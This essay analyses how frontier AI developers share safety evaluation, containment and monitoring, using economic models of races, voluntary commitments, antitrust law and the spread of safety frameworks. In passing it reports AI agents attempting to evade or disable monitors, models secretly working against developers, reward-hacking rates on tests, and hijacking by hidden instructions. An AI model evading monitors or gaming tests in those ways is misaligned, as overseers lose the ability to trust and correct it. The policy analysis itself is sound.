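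Anthropic was also publicly releasing some of its tools, including SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for covert sabotage. Rivals can download these at almost no cost, but their release doesn't show that rivals use them. The exchange is better evidence that developers can test one another's models, though each company ran its own tests and didn't have to adopt the other's.

Some of the work didn't transfer well. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't suit the interface that model needed. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Its auditing agent ran on a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals, so a rival that copied the agent would have to supply its own model without them. The two companies also had to relax some safety filters for each other.

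The exchange revealed few technical secrets, because both companies tested public models. But it required Anthropic to publish that a competitor's model had matched or beaten its own, which a company with weaker results might not want to do.

A later plan for cross-testing failed. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a legally binding pact that would let each company test the other's commercial models without keeping any of the data. Rai wrote on 22 September that the companies were still negotiating, citing a report by The Information. But The Information's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that the talks had already ended, and two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had fallen through after reaching the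 contracts stage.

The same two companies had completed a voluntary exchange a year earlier, so Ehsan overstates the case in blaming a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But the reported terms of that exchange required little of either side. A pact that covered unreleased models or internal records would probably be harder to agree on.

Outside evaluators offer another way to share tests. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models from many developers, has designed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. An evaluator can also use what it learns at one company to design tests for the next. But Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. If the tests are poor, developers that share them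 will also share their faults.

A rival that copies a test doesn't have to design it, but still has to run it. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-question tests can miss problems that appear only as a conversation develops. Tests that cover longer conversations take more time and computing power at every company that adopts them.

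### Containment

Containment is harder to share. A developer can publish principles, such as checking that a test environment is isolated before each run, and report its own failures so that rivals can look for similar ones. But it can't hand over its secure facilities or the engineers who understand its network, and each rival has to adapt the containment measures to its own systems, which are built differently. A full description would also help anyone trying to break in, so even a developer willing to share has a reason to withhold details.

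Publishing failures may carry a legal risk too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general had called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". California might have sued whatever OpenAI had published, but any developer deciding how much to disclose about its next failure will know about the suit.

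Containment slows a developer most while engineers are building it, as OpenAI's two-week pause in training showed. Rivals can keep working during that time, so they get lower risk and a temporary lead but few savings. Critics of investing first describe a similar outcome.

### Monitoring

OpenAI has published the outline of its monitoring system, so a rival can copy the two-stage design. Kumari describes an October 2026 publication in which OpenAI tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. A rival can copy that testing method too, but it can't easily get the recordings, which could show competitors what OpenAI's researchers were working on.

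Outside assessors can pass on some of the lessons. ITPro reported that Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions at OpenAI. METR, which already works inside Anthropic, will assess OpenAI's monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which should make it harder for an assessor to pass secrets to a competitor, but METR's staff could still learn which general approaches work.

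Anthropic and OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring at about the same time. The timing is weak evidence that either copied the other, because both were dealing with the breaches of July 2026.

Even a rival that got the software free would have to pay for the chips to run it. If progress were proportional to computing power, a developer that monitored everything at OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20% would fall about two months behind in a year, compared with a competitor that did no monitoring. The real loss is probably smaller, because monitoring doesn't cover all of a developer's work. Sharing the software can't remove this loss unless the shared version needs less computing power.

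### Early investment and later rules

Economists have studied how lower costs for latecomers affect greenhouse gas regulation. *Emission caps and investment in green technologies* (Biais and Landier, 2025) models firms that decide whether to invest in clean technology and a government that then decides whether to cap emissions, but can't commit to a cap in advance. Early investment makes later investment cheaper, so if many firms invest, a cap costs the others little and the government imposes it. If few invest, a cap would cost too much and the government doesn't impose one. Firms invest when they expect a cap and hold back when they don't, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

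An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for monitoring. Suppose there are many developers, and their costs of building a monitoring system this year are spread evenly from 2 to 12. Next year, building one will cost 10 minus 6 times the share of developers that have already built one. The government values monitoring at 8 per developer and will require it next year if it costs 8 or less.

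If developers expect no rule, none builds early, so next year's cost stays at 10 and the government imposes no rule. If they all expect a rule, the half for whom building early is cheaper than waiting do so. Next year's cost then falls to 7, and the government requires the rest to build too.

The savings also give developers a reason to wait. If next year's cost were 10 regardless of how many built now, and developers were sure of a rule, 80% of them would build now. With the savings, only 50% do, because 30% would rather wait and pay 7 next year. Biais and Landier likewise find that, for a given government policy, a company gains more by delaying when it expects more firms to invest early. In this example, waiting reduces early investment but doesn't prevent the rule. The government would never impose a rule if the cost were 10.

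One leader may be too small to change what the others expect. If there were six developers of equal size and one built early regardless, next year's cost would fall only to 9. If two did, it would fall to 8, which is just low enough for the government to act. Biais and Landier similarly find that an investment fund that controls enough firms can tip the economy into the outcome with a cap.

Biais and Landier's best illustration of falling costs is solar power. Between 2010 and 2023, the world's solar capacity grew 35-fold, and the average cost of solar electricity fell from 46 to 4.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour. They don't claim that the growth caused the whole fall. They also describe a policy that firms' inaction undermined. The European Commission announced a ban on new combustion-engine cars from 2035, but few manufacturers invested much in preparing for it, and the European Union is now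 weakening the policy.

The comparison with solar power overstates how easily rivals can use an AI developer's safety work. Anyone can buy a solar panel, but a rival can learn about a developer's monitoring system only from what the developer publishes or from people who move between companies. If rivals learn little, early investment hardly changes the cost of a later rule.

Early investment could even make a government less willing to act. Biais and Landier show that this happens when the damage from further emissions rises steeply enough as emissions accumulate, because firms that do little then leave the government facing so much harm that it imposes a cap. They think early investment is more likely to make a government more willing to act on climate policy. The reverse may be more likely for AI, since the White House accord followed a series of visible failures.

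### When customers share the safety work

Developers also share safety work with the companies that build products on their models. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a developer first brings a general-purpose model up to some level of safety, and a specialist then raises that level for a particular use. In a simple case, each side's cost is the square of its contribution to safety, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and the two split that revenue equally. With no regulation, each contributes 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5 and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

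Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does. The developer can stop contributing, because the specialist will do all the safety work and still make a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, but the rule has lowered safety to 0.49. A stronger rule that also covers the developer can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each side earns 0.25.

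The two companies couldn't reach this outcome with a simple promise, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation, which binds their partners as well as themselves.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing companies and finds that weak rules don't backfire. Each customer adds to the developer's safety work until it reaches the level it finds worth paying for. If that level is 100 and the developer provides 40, the customer adds 60. A legal minimum below 100 changes nothing, because customers would reach 100 even if the developer did no safety work.

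Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The level of safety a customer would reach alone seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the specialist would stop at 0.25 without the developer's help, so a minimum of 0.49 forces it to replace work that the developer used to do. The timing of the bargain matters too. Laufer and colleagues have the two sides fix their shares of revenue before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share when it cuts back. In Tsoy's model, they settle the fee after the developer invests, so a less safe AI system can earn the developer a lower fee.

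In Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little because it recovers in fees only part of the benefit its work brings to customers. The customers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors. A frontier developer that gives safety tools to its rivals has even less reason to invest than the developer in the model, because its rivals pay no fee. A subsidy or a paid licence for the tools could give it more reason to invest.

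These models are only a rough guide to bargaining among frontier developers, because they concern suppliers and customers, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. But they suggest that a shared standard should cover the developer's own work, since a weak rule on finished products might let the developer leave safety to its customers.

### Whether optional methods slow only careful developers

Some advocates of regulation argue that better safety methods can make the race more dangerous if nobody has to use them. Careful developers adopt each new method and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead, which attracts investment and lets them use stronger models to speed up their own research. The leading developer may then be more reckless than if nobody had invented the method.

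The argument works best for methods that add a new burden. Suppose a careful developer already uses 20% extra computing power for monitoring. If it adopts another method that brings the total to 30%, it can do about 8% less work than before. But if researchers find a way to monitor equally well with only 10% extra, it can do about 9% more work than before. A reckless developer that never monitored gains nothing, unless it starts monitoring because doing so now takes less computing power. So research that reduces the computing power existing methods need can help careful developers catch up.

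Safety practice seems to vary between developers. UA.News reported that Gray Swan tested how often models exploit gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Uneven use of safety methods could explain these differences, but so could other differences in training.

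In the same results, the developers with the lowest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic, also build some of the most capable models, which doesn't fit the prediction that careful developers fall behind. Developers also don't divide neatly into careful and reckless. When Gray Swan tested whether attackers could hijack a model with hidden instructions, the attacks succeeded least often against two models in Google's Gemini 4 family, at rates of 2.3% and 2.5%.

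Monitoring can also save time by preventing accidents, though perhaps less than it takes up. If it slows a developer by two months a year, it would have to prevent about four pauses as long as OpenAI's each year to make up the lost time. The argument is therefore fairly strong for monitoring, given how much it currently slows development, but much weaker for a published test that a developer can run in a few days.

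The table compares the three kinds of investment. Ratings marked "judgement" rest mainly on reasoning, because there is little direct evidence for them.

| Investment | Savings for rivals | Lower risk for rivals | Competitive cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure evaluation | High for published tests; low for secure facilities (judgement) | Moderate (judgement) | Low to moderate, mainly from delays and published weaknesses (judgement) |
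| Containment | Low, mainly from principles and incident reports (judgement) | High (judgement) | High during construction, as with OpenAI's two-week pause; lower afterwards (judgement) |
| Monitoring | Moderate for design and testing; none for running costs unless the shared system is more efficient (judgement) | High (judgement) | Roughly 20% more computing power for monitored work, by OpenAI's estimate |

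## Whether a developer that breaks the standard is seen and answered

Even a developer that can copy a leader's safety tools cheaply has to consider whether the other signatories will keep to the standard. In the worked example, a developer could gain by secretly dropping below it. A rival will therefore accept a demanding standard only if others would notice a breach and respond in a way that left the offender worse off. People who trust voluntary standards expect both conditions to hold. Many who want a common rule doubt that companies can see enough of one another's work to notice a breach, or that they would do much if they did.

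### How soon the others have to notice

Suppose L and R choose their safety levels every month instead of once. They agree on a standard s, and each returns to level 1 permanently if it discovers that the other has cheated. A developer that cheats does best by choosing level 1. It gets (s − 1)²/2 a month more than under the agreement until the other finds out, and (s − 1)(3 − s)/2 a month less afterwards, when it gets its no-agreement payoff. At a standard of 2, the monthly gain and loss are both 0.5.

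Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, and T the number of months before discovery. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if:

monthly gain × (1 − δ^T) ≤ monthly loss × δ^T

The two factors are the shares of the total weight that fall before and after discovery. Putting in the gain and the loss gives a simple limit:

s ≤ 1 + 2δ^T

If δ is 0.9, faster detection raises the highest standard that holds as follows.

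| Months until discovery | Highest standard that holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 2.46 |
| 6 | 2.06 |
| 12 | 1.56 |
| 24 | 1.16 |

The standard of 2, which is best for both developers, holds only if they would discover a breach within about six and a half months. If a breach has probability p of ever being discovered, the highest standard that holds is 1 + 2pδ^T. With a one-month delay and an even chance of discovery, that is 1.9.

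These limits depend heavily on how patient developers are. At the discount rate Gan assumes, 0.25% a month, a standard of about 2.94 would hold despite a year's delay. But a developer may give the future much less weight if it thinks the agreement could collapse for other reasons.

L's own investment also affects the limit. If L would stay at 1.5 whatever R did, R would get 2 after L caught it cheating, the same as it gets from a standard of 2, so R would lose nothing by being discovered. If L would stay at 1.25, R would lose 0.25 a month instead of 0.5, and L would have to discover the breach in less than four months. An unconditional investment can therefore make a standard harder to enforce as well as harder to agree on. But if L instead answers R's breach by cutting its own safety, the public faces two developers that are less careful.

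### A race in which both firms share the danger

In the example, a cheat's advantage ends when the other developer responds, but a real developer might gain a lasting technical lead by cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a race with lasting leads.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold, the level of capability that society can safely handle, rises at a fixed rate g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. Whenever at least one firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. That risk never falls as the distance above the threshold grows. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches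 up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. They compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level advance along the safety threshold and pause if they are slightly beyond it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait.

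A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual risk does.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

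The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to each firm's capability per unit of time, but the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this amount, both firms are better off when both race, despite the danger.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. The firm gives up the full (1 − g)α by slowing down, since its rival doesn't slow down in return. Above this cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader still gains from slowing down for a while.

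When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts on the threshold, slightly ahead. If it waits for a rival that never stops racing and then races too, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448. Waiting loses it only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

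A first mover could matter most in this middle region. If the leader's restraint convinces its rival that both will pace, the rival has good reason to join in, even without a regulator forcing it to. But the leader loses by waiting if the rival's plan doesn't change. The developers in Gan's model can't respond this way because each chooses one pace for the whole race.

Firms also race, even under the pacing strategy, if they start far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster for too long. Developers that agree to restraint late may therefore no longer want to keep to it.

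### What faster safety progress can do

Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Suppose the risk jumps to 0.3 as soon as a firm exceeds the threshold and remains at 0.3 from then on, with α and β as before. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, racing is the only equilibrium. At three-quarters of the racing firm's speed, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at nine-tenths, only pacing is.

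But the risk may start at zero and rise in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress then makes racing less dangerous as well as less rewarding, because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly.

In the same example, with Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3, their formulas imply that racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk rises by more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That threshold falls as safety progress approaches the firms' top speed, but only to 4. If the risk rises by 3.5 per unit, the firms could pace, but they could also keep racing no matter how fast safety advances, so they would still need some way to convince each other to stop.

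This model treats safety progress as free and its rate as outside either firm's control. It supports the claim that faster progress makes restraint easier, but it can't show whether a developer would pay for that progress. Since both firms would benefit, each might leave the expense to the other. Also, not every safety investment raises the threshold. Published research on controlling AI models might raise it for everyone, but stronger isolation at Anthropic does little to make a rival's models safer.

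### When rivals can't see internal models

Developers use their newest AI systems internally before they release them, so another version of the model assumes that a firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its system. Profits and danger also begin at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards.

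Fudenberg and Koh find that if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing at any delay. At or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the delay is. Between the cutoffs, provided that the risk never rises above the upper one, pacing holds only up to a maximum delay. Each firm paces because the other would start racing once it discovered a breach, but that threat weakens as a longer delay allows a bigger head start.

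Under their formula, with the same profit figures and discount rate, g at 0.5 and a constant risk above the threshold, the longest delay pacing can survive is 0.27 units of time when the risk is 0.75 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. At a risk of 0.5, pacing can't survive any delay. The units are arbitrary, so these figures can't be read as months, but they show that firms that see only moderate danger need to know much more about each other than firms that see great danger.

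Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking a developer's internal progress. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment protect its secrets but leave rivals little to respond to. An evaluator could instead tell the other signatories only whether a developer had kept within an agreed limit. Even if each firm could see everything the other did, restraint wouldn't be guaranteed, because racing would remain an equilibrium in the middle region.

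### Which breaches an outsider could notice

A safety standard covers many practices, most of which leave no trace in the model that customers use. The table gives a judgement of what people outside a company and an embedded evaluator inside it could each notice. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the evaluator access Amodei has proposed as covering a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices.

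| Breach | From outside | With an embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that fails an agreed safety test | Likely, by repeating the test after release | Likely, before release |
| Skipping a test on a model for internal use only | Very unlikely | Likely, if the evaluator knows about the model |
| Running a dangerous test without checking its isolation | Unlikely, unless the model affects someone else's systems | Likely, from records of the test |
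| Weakening containment after an inspection | Unlikely before an accident or theft | Possible, through repeated checks |
| Switching off monitoring during a training run | Very unlikely, unless staff report it | Likely, by comparing monitoring records with the use of chips |
| Running a monitor but ignoring its warnings | Very unlikely | Possible, by staging harmless incidents |

Evaluation rules are easiest to enforce for released models, because anyone with access can repeat a test, and the developer can't easily hide the result, though it might dispute it. Gray Swan already compares several companies' models this way.

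Lapses in containment are harder to detect, because most cause no accident. The attack on Hugging Face attracted attention because it struck another company. If the test had stayed inside OpenAI, the same weakness might never have become public. An accident is also weak evidence of a breach, since a developer can follow every rule and still have one. Punishing every accident as a breach would give signatories a reason to hide accidents.

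Monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which helps an evaluator check whether a developer is doing it. If monitoring normally adds 20% to the computing a training run needs, a large run without that addition should raise questions. But the evaluator needs complete records, and some monitoring systems may need less computing power than others. Judging whether staff take the warnings seriously is even harder.

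The earlier formula shows how much access could raise the highest standard that holds. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering an unmonitored training run, and would take a year to do so, that standard is 1.06, barely above what each developer would do alone. If evaluators have a 70% chance of discovering it, and would take two months, the standard is 2.13. These probabilities are invented, but the results suggest that companies could enforce strict rules on released models with little inspection, while strict rules on internal use would require regular access.

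A developer that lets evaluators in before its rivals do makes its own promises more believable. Anthropic's early agreement with METR could therefore help persuade rivals to sign a standard if they fear being the only ones to comply. But it couldn't make Anthropic confident that those rivals would keep to the standard, because Anthropic learns nothing from it about their compliance.

### Penalties for breaking a voluntary promise

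Once a breach is noticed, someone has to respond. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines penalties in a model where teams tend to copy whoever is doing best.

Two teams race for a prize. In each round, a team can pay to work safely, or work unsafely for free and move faster. A team that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. In one version, safety costs 1 a round, the teams divide a market worth 4 a round, the race lasts 100 rounds on average and the prize is 10,000.

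If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on how risky the unsafe work is. If the risk is below 33%, unsafe work spreads and the teams are better off with it. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work still spreads, though the teams would be better off if both worked safely. Above 78%, safe work spreads by itself.

A penalty for all unsafe work helps when risk is in the middle range. When risk is low, it can make the teams worse off by discouraging worthwhile fast work, and a regulator may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let each team decide whether to promise to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and only a team that breaks it faces a penalty, which slows it down. Either the other team imposes the penalty, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution imposes it.

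Han and colleagues found that this arrangement produced more safety in the middle range than penalties alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking when risk was low. Voluntary promises worked only with some form of enforcement. The promise is also conditional, because teams that sign in good faith work unsafely if their opponent refuses to sign. A team that refuses therefore can't count on its opponent to work safely.

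When the teams have to punish each other, some keep their own promises but leave the expense of punishment to others. Frontier developers might do the same if punishing a rival meant losing a supplier or a customer. Having an outside institution punish violations avoids this problem, but the institution needs the authority to impose penalties.

The model is less reassuring about a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because it assumes a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. "Better off" therefore doesn't account for harm to the public or the other team. Leaving non-signatories alone makes sense when they mostly endanger themselves, but much less sense when one of them could cause a disaster for everyone.

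### One promise for all or a separate promise for each

The form of a promise affects both how much developers agree to and how easily they can recognise a breach. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three forms in a theoretical analysis and a laboratory experiment. The ifo Institute's *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* reports that individual commitments, like those in the Paris Agreement on climate change, and complex common commitments, like those in the Kyoto Protocol, tended to have only limited success. A uniform common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price for everyone, could promote more ambitious cooperation.

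In the worked example, each developer chooses level 1 if they make individual commitments. If each instead proposes a common standard and the lower proposal binds both, either can safely propose more than 1, because neither will have to do more than the other. Both then propose 2, the common level they like best.

A uniform standard still works if R's costs are moderately higher than L's. If R's cost is 0.6 times the square of its level, compared with 0.5 for L, R proposes a standard of about 1.67. Total safety is then 3.33, compared with 1.83 without an agreement. But if R's cost is 0.8 times the square, R would refuse, because even its preferred common standard of 1.25 gives it a payoff of 1.25, compared with about 1.31 without an agreement. A uniform rule therefore suits developers with similar costs, and might need an exemption or cheaper tools for one whose monitoring costs are unusually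 high.

If each of the six signatories to the White House accord writes its own minimum for internal controls, the accord will resemble a set of individual commitments, and the experiment gives reason to expect little from those. A single minimum for all six would be more promising, and an auditor could apply the same test to every company. But the experiment was about negotiating climate commitments, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

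### What competition law permits

Agreements between competitors carry a legal risk that unilateral investment doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

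Joint safety tests would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than a coordinated pause, which a court could see as an agreement to restrict output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to temporary restrictions with a proven link to safety.

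Companies worry about antitrust law even where their plans may be legal. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, though a company can still ask the department to review a specific proposal. Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination earlier in 2024 (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

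In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers needn't wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

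Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the two would protect the largest companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

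One possible model is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about threats without antitrust trouble. By analogy, developers could probably warn one another about a containment failure. According to Mondaq, the statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate on capabilities, output or release dates. Yet a developer needs to know about a rival's unreleased capabilities to enforce the kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe. An independent evaluator that reported only whether each company had complied would reveal less and probably be easier to defend under antitrust law.

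On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that they did so mainly on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, SpaceXAI's chief executive Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, all publicly supported it. The subscribers argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

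*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The judge decided only whether the claims stay together, which does little to show whether public statements of support amount to an illegal agreement.

On 12 November, several nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

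The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). If courts accept that distinction, a developer that pays for more monitoring faces little antitrust risk. A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do faces more, because a rival's acceptance could turn the promise into an agreement. Antitrust law may therefore discourage developers from making the conditional commitments that would best protect their bargaining position, and lead them to invest alone or ask for a common rule instead.

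## How safety frameworks spread and weakened among AI developers, 2023 to early 2026

Company safety frameworks are the longest record of how AI developers respond when one of them acts first. In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities its models might gain and the safeguards it would then put in place. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Writing a framework requires little of a developer, but protecting a model from state-backed thieves or stopping its training can make the developer fall behind its competitors. Rivals were much slower to adopt those measures.

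### From one framework to twelve

Developers were already cooperating before Anthropic published its policy. On 21 July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice (Axios, *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers*, 2023).

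On 19 September, Anthropic (2023) issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) based loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would secure the weights so well that criminals would probably fail to steal them and a state could do so only at great expense. It also promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

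Nobody could yet estimate what it would take to keep that promise. Anthropic hadn't defined ASL-4, and it warned that the standard might require solving open research problems, such as how to show from a model's inner workings that the model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It graded models from low to critical in four risk areas. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. It defined "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm.

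Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were the nearest thing to a shared standard that the leading developers had, but each company chose its own thresholds. They therefore worked like a set of individual commitments, which tend to produce less cooperation than a single level of commitment for everyone.

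Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published theirs later, and several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the days before the Paris deadline. Some signatories missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft ready.

### What rivals copied and what it cost them

The format, a public document with a list of dangerous abilities and a promise to test for them, spread most easily. Anthropic aimed for its approach to spread, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes that approach as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

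A developer can adopt a safety framework without constraining itself much, because it decides what counts as crossing a threshold. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank IAPS that compared company policy with British government guidance, suggested numerical thresholds, such as classing a model as ASL-4 if its risk before safeguards exceeded 0.01% a year. Developers have mostly described their thresholds in words instead, which leaves them more room for judgement.

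One expensive safeguard did spread. Anthropic switched on its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable protections that July. But the two companies' models were gaining similar biological knowledge at about the same time, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards once a model reached its high-risk level, so OpenAI may have been keeping its own commitment rather than following Anthropic. Even so, this suggests that a framework that is easy to publish can commit a company to an expensive safeguard later.

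The promise to stop is harder to assess. Rivals did copy it on paper, since versions of it appeared in OpenAI's first framework and the Seoul commitments. But no developer publicly reported stopping a training run under such a rule before 2026. Either no model had crossed the relevant threshold or no company was willing to say that one had.

Developers also loosened their frameworks for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic began running its regular tests every six months instead of every three, because it found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over other work. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt would trigger further tests instead of stricter safeguards.

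OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, reducing its areas of risk from four to three. Fortune (2025) reported that testing whether models could spread disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Under the old framework, a model would have reached the critical level if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Competition may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't show that it did.

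### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy did not allow the company to lower its standards because of competitors. The policy required Anthropic to measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, and a footnote explained that another company's dangerous model wouldn't make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

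Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. According to GovAI, the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it noted that some safeguards benefit society much less unless developers apply them widely, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

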